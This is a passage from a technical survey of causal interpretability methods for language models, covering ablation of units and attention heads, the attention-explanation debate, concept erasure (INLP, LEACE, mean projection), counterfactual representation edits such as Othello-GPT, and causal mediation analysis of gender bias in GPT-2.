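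where y is 1 if the right answer is plural and 0 if it is singular. Giulianelli and colleagues chose a step size η of 0.5 by experiment. Suppose the subject is singular but the probe gives the plural a probability of 0.7. The state then moves by −0.35 times w. If the squared length of w is 2, the probe's probability for the plural falls to about 0.54. Had the probe already given the plural only 0.02, the state would hardly have moved, so the method mostly alters states that the probe reads wrongly.

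The model's accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on the original sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on nonsense versions, in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the original ones. The test set was small, with 41 original sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, so the gains amount to three more correct answers out of 41 and 18 more out of 369.

In the example about the official estimate, the unaltered model narrowly preferred "suggest", with a log-probability of −5.70 compared with −5.75 for "suggests". After the correction, it preferred "suggests", with −5.69 compared with −6.44 for "suggest". The scores of the words in between changed by about 0.02 at most, and a check on a small corpus found no strong effect on the model's predictions in general. Several words after the correction, probes still read the right grammatical number more accurately than they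 did without it, including from the LSTM's gates, which the correction had not directly altered.

Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that their probes had picked up features the model uses, not accidental patterns in a high-dimensional space. Nudging the hidden states affected the model's verb predictions, so the experiment does rule out the simplest worry about probing, that the probes had read something that doesn't affect the output, like h2 in the earlier toy network.

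The rise in accuracy is less impressive as an improvement to the model because step 3 uses the correct answer, which isn't available when a model predicts the next word of a new text. Using the answer is fair in a causal test, where the researcher has to choose some direction to push, but it also means that any direction that influences the verb would raise accuracy when pushed the right way.

Showing that a hidden unit can influence the output also doesn't show that the network normally uses it. Suppose a network has three hidden units, h1 = x, h2 = x and h3 = −x, and its output is 3h1 + h2 + h3. The last two units cancel on every input, so the output would be the same without them. Yet a probe can read x from h2, and raising h2 alone by 1 raises the output by 1, so an experimenter might conclude that the network computes its answer through h2. Giulianelli and colleagues compared corrected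 runs with untouched ones, and that comparison cannot distinguish this situation from one where the model normally relies on the direction that the probe found.

### Removing units and attention heads

Lakretz and colleagues took a more drastic approach with the same language model, setting each unit to zero, one at a time. They tested agreement on sentences built to a pattern, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Two units in the second layer, 776 and 988, stood out. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the model preferred the right verb. A dash marks a drop of less than 10 percent, and guessing would score 50.

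| Sentence opening | Full model | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| Natural sentences, mixed types | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy only on sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 lowered it only on sentences with singular subjects. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence than a single drop in accuracy, because general damage to the network would probably affect both kinds of sentence.

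Zeroing any single unit had little effect on short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". Lakretz and colleagues found ten further units that track the grammatical number of the most recent noun, whether or not it is the subject. Zeroing all ten together impaired performance on these short sentences significantly more than zeroing random groups of ten units, based on a comparison with 1,000 such groups.

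Lakretz and colleagues also looked for units that track sentence structure by training a probe to predict how deeply each word sits in the parse tree. Zeroing the units with the largest probe weights reduced accuracy in most of the tasks with an intervening noun. One of these units, unit 1150, stays active from the subject until the verb and then drops sharply. Its exceptionally strong connections to the two number units push their forget gates towards keeping stored information and their input gates towards blocking new information, so unit 1150 in effect protects the subject's number until the verb arrives. The team could describe this mechanism because they combined ablation with readings of the gates and weights.

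In transformers, the attention head was the obvious part to remove. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros in an English–French translation model. Of the 96 heads that the encoder uses to relate source words to one another, only eight made a statistically significant difference when removed, and in four of those cases the translations improved. Many layers worked about as well with one head as with sixteen. The clearest exception was the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence, where keeping only the best head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

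The heads were much less dispensable as a group. Michel and colleagues ranked them by the average size of the error's slope with respect to each head's on-off coefficient, essentially Mozer and Smolensky's estimate, and removed them in order from the least important. They could remove about 20 percent of the heads from the translation model, and 40 percent from a version of BERT trained for natural language inference, before performance noticeably suffered. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. They described a head they could remove without loss as "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualification matters because when two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both may greatly reduce performance.

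In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model and lost only 0.15 BLEU points. This need not contradict the point above, because they continued to train the encoder while removing heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and added a penalty for every gate likely to stay open, so the model learned to work with fewer heads. They froze the decoder so that it could not take over the encoder's work.

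Voita and colleagues had already found that some heads attend to the next or previous word, some to a word in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb's subject, and one to the rarest words in the sentence. These specialised heads tended to remain longest. As the number of heads fell further, those that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations too. The experiment shows how few heads a translation model can learn to work with. It is weaker evidence about how the original 48 heads divided the work, because the model had changed by the end.

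### The dispute over attention

In 2019 researchers also argued about attention weights. In a typical text classifier of the time, an LSTM produced a hidden state for each word, an attention component gave each state a weight, and the final layer predicted from the weighted average of the states. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map over the text and treated the highlighted words as the reason for the prediction.

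Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this by changing the weights while holding the hidden states fixed. They shuffled the weights for each text 100 times, and also searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" gave practically the same prediction. Results like this were common, although shuffling changed the prediction substantially for medical records that indicated diabetes, where a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace thought predictions often stayed nearly the same probably because each word's hidden state also contains information about the words around it, so a large weight on "was" may still bring in information about "waste".

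Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the manipulation. Jain and Wallace had cut the weights loose from the component that computes them, and had searched for new weights separately for each text. An average film review in the data had 179 tokens, which gives the search 179 weights to adjust in order to preserve a single number. It would be surprising if it failed. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fair opponent would be a complete model that produces different weights on every text by itself. They trained such models to minimise

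TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term measures how far the new model's predictions are from the original's, the second measures how far apart the two models' attention weights are, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found models that predicted about as well with substantially different attention weights, but the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler classifier that looks at words one by one. On film reviews, this classifier had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative model's weights. The original weights evidently contained useful information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter still accepted that such alternatives should worry anyone looking for a single faithful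 explanation in attention.

A simpler check of theirs undermined the original experiment more. They retrained the classifiers with all attention weights fixed to be equal, and on one set of news articles the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a task barely needs attention, shuffling the weights will change little, and the result is not evidence about attention in tasks that do need it.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Jain and Wallace intervened on one model and showed that, with its hidden states held fixed, its output often did not depend on where the attention weights fell. Training a second model cannot overturn that result. But they had given the classifier attention weights that its own attention component might never produce, a limitation they acknowledged. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith tried a smaller change.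 They set only the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the classifier's decision flipped. Comparing this with zeroing a random weight gave a "tentatively positive" picture of attention, though in many cases neither change flipped the decision.

### What zeroing leaves open

Ablation can also put a network in an unnatural state, since zero may be far from a unit's usual values. The number units that Lakretz and colleagues found may be an exception. In their account, the singular unit stores a value only when the subject is singular, so zeroing it should roughly reproduce its state after a plural subject. Zeroing is riskier for a unit whose activity is nearly constant. Mozer and Smolensky had pointed out that such a unit does no more than a fixed bias could, but later layers have adjusted to the constant, so zeroing the unit can still harm performance. A researcher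 might then credit the unit with information it never carried.

Setting neurons by hand carries the same risk. A standard LSTM's outputs always lie between −1 and 1, but the values Bau and colleagues used to change tense included −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. The decoder was therefore responding to inputs that never occurred in its training.

A drop in performance also does not show what the missing part was doing. Bau and colleagues found that some of their ten highest-ranked neurons mostly tracked a word's position in the sentence, while others mostly tracked its identity. Zeroing fifty neurons together lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, but that loss does not separate these contributions. Michel and colleagues likewise found heads that mattered but did not learn what those heads did.

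If switching off a unit has no effect, the network may contain a duplicate of it, or other components may compensate for its loss. The test may also not be sensitive enough to detect the unit's role. Zeroing the singular unit had little effect on the mixed set of natural sentences, so a researcher who used only those sentences would have missed one of the two most important units in the model.

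## Removing or reversing a property in a representation, from 2020

Zeroing a unit removes all the information it carries, and a property such as part of speech may be spread across hundreds of units. From 2020, researchers tried to delete one property from an activation and leave the rest unchanged. If a model predicts words less well once its activations no longer reveal part of speech, it was probably using part of speech. If its predictions don't change, it probably didn't need that information at that point in the network. Finding what to delete is the hard part, and researchers went back to probes to do it.

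### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), originally to stop classifiers from using information such as gender. A linear probe with weights W sees an activation x only through the product Wx. The vectors that W turns into zero form its nullspace, and projecting x onto the nullspace gives the closest vector to x from which the probe learns nothing. For a probe with a single weight vector w of length 1, the projection is

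Px = x − (w · x)w

Suppose activations have two entries and a probe with w = (0.6, 0.8) labels a word plural when w · x is positive. A plural word at (2, 1) scores 2, and a singular word at (−1, −2) scores −2.2. Projecting out w moves them to (0.8, −0.6) and (0.32, −0.24), where both score 0. One projection is not enough to remove the distinction, because the two points lie on the same line through the origin at distances 1 and 0.4, and a new probe along that line with a threshold of 0.7 could separate them.

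INLP therefore works in rounds.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Each round removes one direction for a property with two labels, such as grammatical number, and up to one direction per label for a property with more. In the example above, a second round would leave every word at the origin. Real activations have hundreds of dimensions, so some information usually remains, but removing a property over many rounds can also remove a lot of other information.

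Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors, using words that leaned towards "he" or "she". After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100 to 49.3 percent. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4 percent, whereas removing ten hand-chosen directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7 percent. However, a small non-linear network could still identify a word's group 85 percent of the time after 35 rounds.

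### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to test which properties BERT uses to predict words. The method removed a property from the final layer's 768-entry activation for each word, then had BERT predict the word from what was left. In the main experiment the word was not masked in the input, so the unaltered model was right about 94 percent of the time.

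Removing so many dimensions might itself lower accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. In a second control, they attached the correct label, encoded as a vector of 32 numbers, to the altered activation and retrained the prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the label can make up for whatever the removal destroyed. The table gives accuracies in percent.

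| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words, property removed | Words, random removal | Words, label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
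| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

A probe correctly identified whether a word started a phrase 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for guessing, yet removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing the property hurt word prediction. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase results show that a high probe score does not guarantee that the model uses the property.

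The evidence that BERT uses a property was strongest for coarse part of speech. Removing it did far more damage than a random removal, and restoring the label repaired the damage. Elazar and colleagues repeated the removal with the word hidden from BERT, as in training. Accuracy fell from 78.0 to 4.3 percent on conjunctions and from 82.3 to 16.6 percent on determiners, such as "the", but only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent on nouns. BERT now often predicted words that carry content in place of grammatical words, such as "rotate" where the text had "and". This makes sense if part of speech mainly helps BERT decide when a grammatical word is due.

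The dependency result was much less clear, because INLP had removed 738 of 768 directions and removing that many at random was nearly as destructive.

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers. When they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, later layers largely recovered it, and probe accuracy there fell by only 6 to 13 points. Erasing a property at one layer therefore does not keep it out of the rest of the network. With the word hidden, removing information about phrase starts from layers 5 and 7 somewhat hurt BERT's predictions, so the phrase result does not mean that BERT never uses phrase boundaries. It may use them only before the final layer.

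### Properties that travel together

A classifier that judges the sentiment of news articles might react to a politician's name or to the adjectives that tend to accompany it. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, tried to separate such concepts by retraining a copy of BERT. During retraining, a second classifier is trained to predict the unwanted concept from the copy's activations, while the copy's weights are adjusted to make that classifier fail. Other training tasks preserve "control" concepts that correlate with the unwanted one. Feder and colleagues then estimated the concept's effect by comparing the sentiment classifier's predictions when it used the original BERT with its predictions when it used the altered copy. Three of their four datasets had pairs of texts that differed in the concept, so they could check their estimates against the real effect. Elazar and colleagues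 chose not to retrain because retraining produces a different model, and they wanted to study the original.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argued that both approaches can fail because both depend on a classifier to identify the concept. One of their cases was natural language inference, where sentences containing words such as "nobody" or "never" contradict the premise more often than others do. Suppose an activation has two entries, one that is positive when the sentence contains a negation and one that is positive when it contradicts the premise. Consider these four training examples:

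| Negation entry | Contradiction entry | Correct answer for a negation probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | no |
| 3 | −1 | yes |
| −3 | 1 | no |

A probe could classify all four examples correctly from the negation entry alone, with the closest examples at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that adds the two entries also classifies all four correctly, but its closest examples are 1.41 away. Many training methods favour the wider margin, so they produce the second probe even though the contradiction entry adds nothing to its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the other feature matches the concept in the examples nearest the boundary.

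INLP would then project out the direction of the sum. A new sentence at (3, 1), which contains a negation and contradicts the premise, would move to (1, −1). A classifier that uses only the contradiction entry, and not negation, would misclassify this sentence.

Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in real models. They trained classifiers on data where the concept never varied, so that the classifiers could not learn to use it, and then applied INLP. On the natural language inference data, accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP. On two sets of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60 percent. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers used the concepts. Adversarial retraining also failed, and in one test it made a classifier start using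 a concept it had not used before.

A random control is a weak check here, because random directions are unlikely to align with the features that matter for the task. Restoring the label is a better check, because knowing that a sentence contains a negation cannot fully make up for lost information about whether it contradicts the premise.

### Erasing with fewer directions

The collateral damage from INLP grows with each round. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues proposed mean projection, which does not train a classifier. For each label, the researcher computes the difference between the average activation of examples with that label and the average activation of all other examples. A single projection then removes the directions of all these differences. On gendered word vectors, one projection kept linear classifiers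 from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that equal averages are both necessary and sufficient to erase a label from a linear probe's view, in the sense that under any convex loss, including the standard loss for training probes, the probe cannot do better than ignoring the activation and giving a fixed answer. A linear probe's average score for a group of activations equals its score for the group's average. If every label has the same average activation, the probe's average scores are therefore the same for every label.

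Many edits make the averages equal. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance, among all edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and a constant shift:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all activations. The matrix W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions in which the labels' averages then differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes the differences between the averages. With k labels, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, it removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

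The guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose that one number in an activation is 0 for every singular word, −1 for half of the plural words and 1 for the other half. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would leave this number unchanged, and a linear probe trained in the usual way would learn nothing from it. But the later layers of a transformer are not linear, so they could still identify every plural word by checking whether the number differs from 0. Belrose and colleagues suspected that no practical method could prevent every possible non-linear function from recovering a property without destroying other information, unless researchers knew in detail how the data were generated.

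Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the amnesic probing experiments. INLP removed 779 directions for dependency labels, 765 for fine part of speech and 240 for coarse part of speech. Mean projection and LEACE needed to remove 41, 45 and 12 directions, respectively, for the same three properties. The table shows BERT's word prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any removal.

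| Removal | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random, same number as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Random, same number as mean projection | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random, same number as LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

For dependency labels and fine part of speech, removing random directions did more damage than INLP. One likely reason is that removing about 770 random directions erases nearly all of a 768-dimensional space, while INLP's directions seem to overlap. In a version of the experiment with masked words, INLP removed 738 directions for dependency labels but reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425. INLP is therefore too destructive to test whether BERT uses dependency labels, and the failed control does not show that BERT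 ignores them.

Mean projection and LEACE passed the control for all three properties. Restoring the correct labels also brought accuracy back to about 97 percent in every case, compared with 87 percent for dependency labels after INLP.

All three methods support the 2020 conclusion that BERT uses coarse part of speech, but the effect is much smaller than it first appeared. Removing this property caused a drop of 32 points in the original test, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. BERT also seems to use dependency labels and fine part of speech, although the original evidence for dependency labels was too weak to show this. Of the three properties, fine part of speech now matters most, whereas removing dependency labels caused the largest drop in 2020. Removing coarse part of speech still mostly harms performance on grammatical words such as determiners and conjunctions.

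Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not retest phrase boundaries or named entities because the data were unavailable. The criticisms of INLP apply less to the phrase-boundary result. Excessive removal tends to make a property look important when it isn't, but here INLP removed at most 36 directions and did no harm. It is still uncertain whether BERT uses phrase boundaries in some non-linear way.

Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to every layer of larger models, where INLP cannot be used without reducing the output to gibberish. They fitted the erasure one layer at a time because each edit changes the activations that reach the next layer. Removing part of speech from Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random removal left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so the measured effect again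 depended heavily on the method. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, LEACE raised the error from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, worse than the 2.66 bits from predicting words by frequency alone. Losing only part of speech should not hurt a model that much, so these small edits probably cause further damage as they accumulate over many layers.

Mean projection and LEACE also alter properties that are correlated with the one being removed. If sentences with negations contradict the premise more often, the averages for sentences with and without negations will also differ in the contradiction entry, so equalising them will alter that entry. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a newer method, SPLINCE, which gives the same protection against linear probes but preserves the covariance between the activations and the labels of the main task. To use it, a researcher has to know in advance which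 relationship to protect.

### Reversing a property

Many kinds of damage make a model less accurate, so a drop in accuracy after deletion is hard to interpret. If a researcher instead changes a property from one value to another, linguistic theory often predicts which way the model's answer should move.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used sentences with two valid parses. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing verb is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. Tucker and colleagues trained probes to predict distances in the parse tree, as Hewitt and Manning had done, and then adjusted BERT's activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched one of the two parses. The method resembles the mid-sentence corrections of Giulianelli and colleagues, but its purpose is to switch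 BERT between valid readings rather than to correct an error.

When Tucker and colleagues edited BERT's activations to encode the parse that calls for a plural verb, BERT gave plural verbs a higher probability. The effect was significant in several layers, including 6 to 14. Probes with three layers worked better than linear ones, which suggests that simpler probes are not always better. Edits made with a probe for a word's depth in the parse tree had no consistent effect, although that probe also read BERT's activations accurately. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, no probe produced consistent effects, even though the edits changed the encoded parse as intended. That version encoded syntax about as well as the first model, but only the first seemed to use it in these tests.

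Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, turned INLP into a tool for reversing a property. Their method, AlterRep, keeps the directions that INLP finds and changes an activation's position along them. They studied sentences such as "The skater that the officers love is happy", where the verb should agree with "skater" because it lies outside the relative clause "that the officers love". INLP supplied eight directions w₁ to w₈ that separate words inside such clauses from words outside them. If h is the activation at the verb and h_N is the part of it outside these directions, the edited versions are

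h(inside) = h_N + α Σᵢ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ

h(outside) = h_N − α Σᵢ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ

With α set to 4, a component of −0.5 becomes 2 in the "inside" version and −2 in the "outside" version. The sentences used to find the directions had only past-tense verbs, which in English mostly look the same in singular and plural, so the directions were unlikely to encode grammatical number directly.

If BERT follows English grammar, the "inside" edit should make it choose "are", to agree with "officers". The edit raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, from 8 percent. The "outside" edit lowered that probability by at most 2 points overall, but by up to 16 in the sentences that BERT had originally got wrong. When the two nouns were both singular or both plural, neither edit made a significant difference, as expected from the grammar. Edits along random directions did not produce this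 pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause had a similar but weaker effect on other types.

The predicted effects appeared only in BERT's middle layers, although probes could detect clause boundaries accurately in every layer. This suggests more strongly than the amnesic result for phrase starts that a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the output, because the same edit works in some layers and fails in others. The failures are still ambiguous, since BERT might encode clause boundaries differently in those layers.

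### Rewriting a game board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, asked whether a model trained only on sequences of moves would keep track of the board. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any enemy discs trapped in a line between two of their own. The model received each game as a list of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before. Memorisation could not explain this, because a model did almost as well when its training data left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

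Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent on the untrained network.

To test whether the model used this information, they chose a square and adjusted the activation at the latest move by gradient descent until the probe's output changed to a different colour for that square. They repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting point onwards, because later layers also use the unedited activations from earlier moves, which partly undo the change. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors (illegal moves included or legal moves missed)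 without the edit and about 0.12 with it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so memorised training positions alone could not explain the results.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" after every move. To work out the disc's colour, a probe would have to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do. When they relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy. They could then flip a disc by adding a single vector at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors.

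Given this finding, erasing "black" and "white" from Othello-GPT with LEACE would probably have left most of the record of ownership in place. A researcher who then saw the model play well might have concluded that it didn't need its representation of the board. LEACE's guarantee applies to the labels the researcher supplies, which may not be the categories the model uses.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the model's encoding of the board does not fully explain its moves. Late in the game, the model often arrives at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Editing the encoding still changed the model's moves at this stage, so it may combine the board with simpler shortcuts, such as checking which squares are empty. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game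 and found similar encodings of the board in all of them. The encoding therefore seems less likely to be peculiar to one network, though this finding does not show how the other models use it.

Othello suits this kind of experiment unusually well because its rules determine exactly which moves should become legal after an edit. In ordinary language, researchers rarely know everything that should change with a property or everything that should stay the same. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues therefore changed the sentence itself in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022). To make a Spanish programmer female, they replaced "el programador talentoso" with "la programadora talentosa" and left the rest of the sentence alone. Probes that had identified gender from whole-sentence activations with over 90 percent accuracy fell to about 60 percent when the data included such altered sentences,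 so they had probably been relying on other words that tend to occur with one gender. Running a model on both versions also gives researchers two sets of activations that the model itself produced, which activation patching requires.

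## Causal mediation analysis applied to language models, 2020 to 2021

With activations from two matched inputs, a researcher can ask how much of the difference between the outputs passes through a particular neuron or attention head. Statisticians had already defined such quantities for treatments and diseases, in a field called causal mediation analysis. In 2020 a group based largely at Harvard applied these definitions to language models, and Mueller and colleagues credit that work with making causal interpretability more popular.

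### A drug, a headache and an aspirin

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients tend to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect recovery directly or through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

The two effects are hard to separate. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that the most common method, adjusting statistically for the intermediate variable, can bias the estimates. Even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate the effects without special assumptions.

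One can measure the direct effect by holding the aspirin dose fixed while changing the drug. The indirect effect is harder to measure, because holding a variable fixed can't block the direct route while leaving the route through aspirin open. Pearl's solution was to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug, so that any change must come from the aspirin.

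Let x be taking the drug and x* not taking it. Z(x) is the aspirin dose a patient would take on the drug, and Y(x, z) is the patient's outcome with drug status x and aspirin dose z. For one patient, the three effects are

Total effect: TE = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

Natural direct effect: NDE = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

Researchers usually average each effect over many patients. Suppose the drug adds 5 points to a health score, an aspirin adds 2, and patients take one aspirin if they are on the drug and none otherwise. The drug's direct effect is 5 points, its indirect effect through aspirin is 2, and its total effect is 7.

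The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems like this one, but not in general. Pearl considered a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated, and the drug does nothing without it. If aspirin alone doesn't help either, the indirect effect is also zero. Yet the patient recovers when given the drug, so the total effect is as large as it could be.

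Pearl called these effects natural because the patient's own behaviour determines the mediator's value. In a controlled direct effect, the researcher picks one dose for everybody. If that dose is one aspirin, the drug does have a direct effect on the patient in the last example. Zeroing a neuron is closer to the controlled approach because the researcher picks the value, while copying a neuron's value from a run on another input follows the natural approach.

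### Why a network is easier to test than a patient

To calculate a natural effect for one patient, a researcher needs to know how much aspirin that patient would take both with and without the drug. The researcher can observe only one of these amounts, because nobody can observe the same unit under both treatment and control at the same time. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

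Holland described two ways around the problem. Statisticians compare averages over large groups, usually with random assignment. Laboratory scientists often apply both treatments to the same object, one after the other. This works if the object's response doesn't depend on when it is tested and the first treatment has no lasting effect, as most of us assume about a light switch. These assumptions are often implausible for people, and Holland considered them generally untestable.

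A trained language model's weights stay fixed, and nothing from one run carries over to the next unless the program deliberately keeps it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made this a central argument of *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. These properties let them run the same sentence with and without a change, record every neuron in both runs, and calculate the effects for that sentence directly.

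They also wanted to combine probing with behavioural testing, which had mostly been separate lines of research. Probing doesn't examine a model's predictions, while behavioural tests check a model's answers to carefully constructed sentences but don't show which parts of the model produced those answers. An indirect effect links a particular component to a particular change in the output.

The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted a shorter version of the paper, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, in 2020. One reviewer objected that mediation analysis normally assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both the mediator and the outcome, and suggested that residual connections might violate this assumption. This would be a serious problem if researchers only observed neurons, as epidemiologists observe people taking aspirin. But Vig and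 colleagues set the neurons themselves, which breaks the link between a neuron and whatever normally determines its value.

Researchers can make any intervention on a model, but some may not be informative. Changing one neuron and leaving its neighbours alone may create a combination of values that no real sentence produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) argues that causal interventions rest on the assumption that the states they create are realistic for the model.

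### One neuron's share of the effect

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, a family of transformers that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "The nurse said that", the model considers "she" much more likely than "he". Their treatment was a change to the prompt, the mediator was a neuron or an attention head, and the outcome was the ratio

y = p(he) / p(she)

For professions that people associate with men, such as "doctor", they put "she" in the numerator instead, so that a value below 1 always meant a stereotyped prediction. They then replaced the profession with a word for the gender opposite to the stereotype, changing "nurse" to "man" or "doctor" to "woman".

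| Prompt | p(he) | p(she) | Ratio y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

Ratios differ enormously from prompt to prompt, so Vig and colleagues measured proportional changes where Pearl had used differences. With the rounded ratios in the table, the total effect is

TE = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

The logarithm of y is the logit difference between "he" and "she", and changing the word moves it from about −2.0 to 2.6.

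One neuron's indirect effect takes two runs to measure, plus an ordinary run on the nurse prompt for comparison.

1. Run the model on "The man said that" and save the neuron's value at the word "man".
2. Run it on "The nurse said that", but set the same neuron at the word "nurse" to the saved value.
3. Let the rest of the computation proceed, and read off the probabilities of "he" and "she".
4. Divide the new ratio by the original 0.14 and subtract 1.

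For example, if the ratio rose to 0.21, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.5. To measure the direct effect, one instead runs the model on the man prompt while holding the neuron at its value from the nurse prompt.

These steps are what was later named activation patching. Other researchers at the time were using the same operation, under the name interchange intervention, to test whether a network follows a stated algorithm.

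### How the experiments worked

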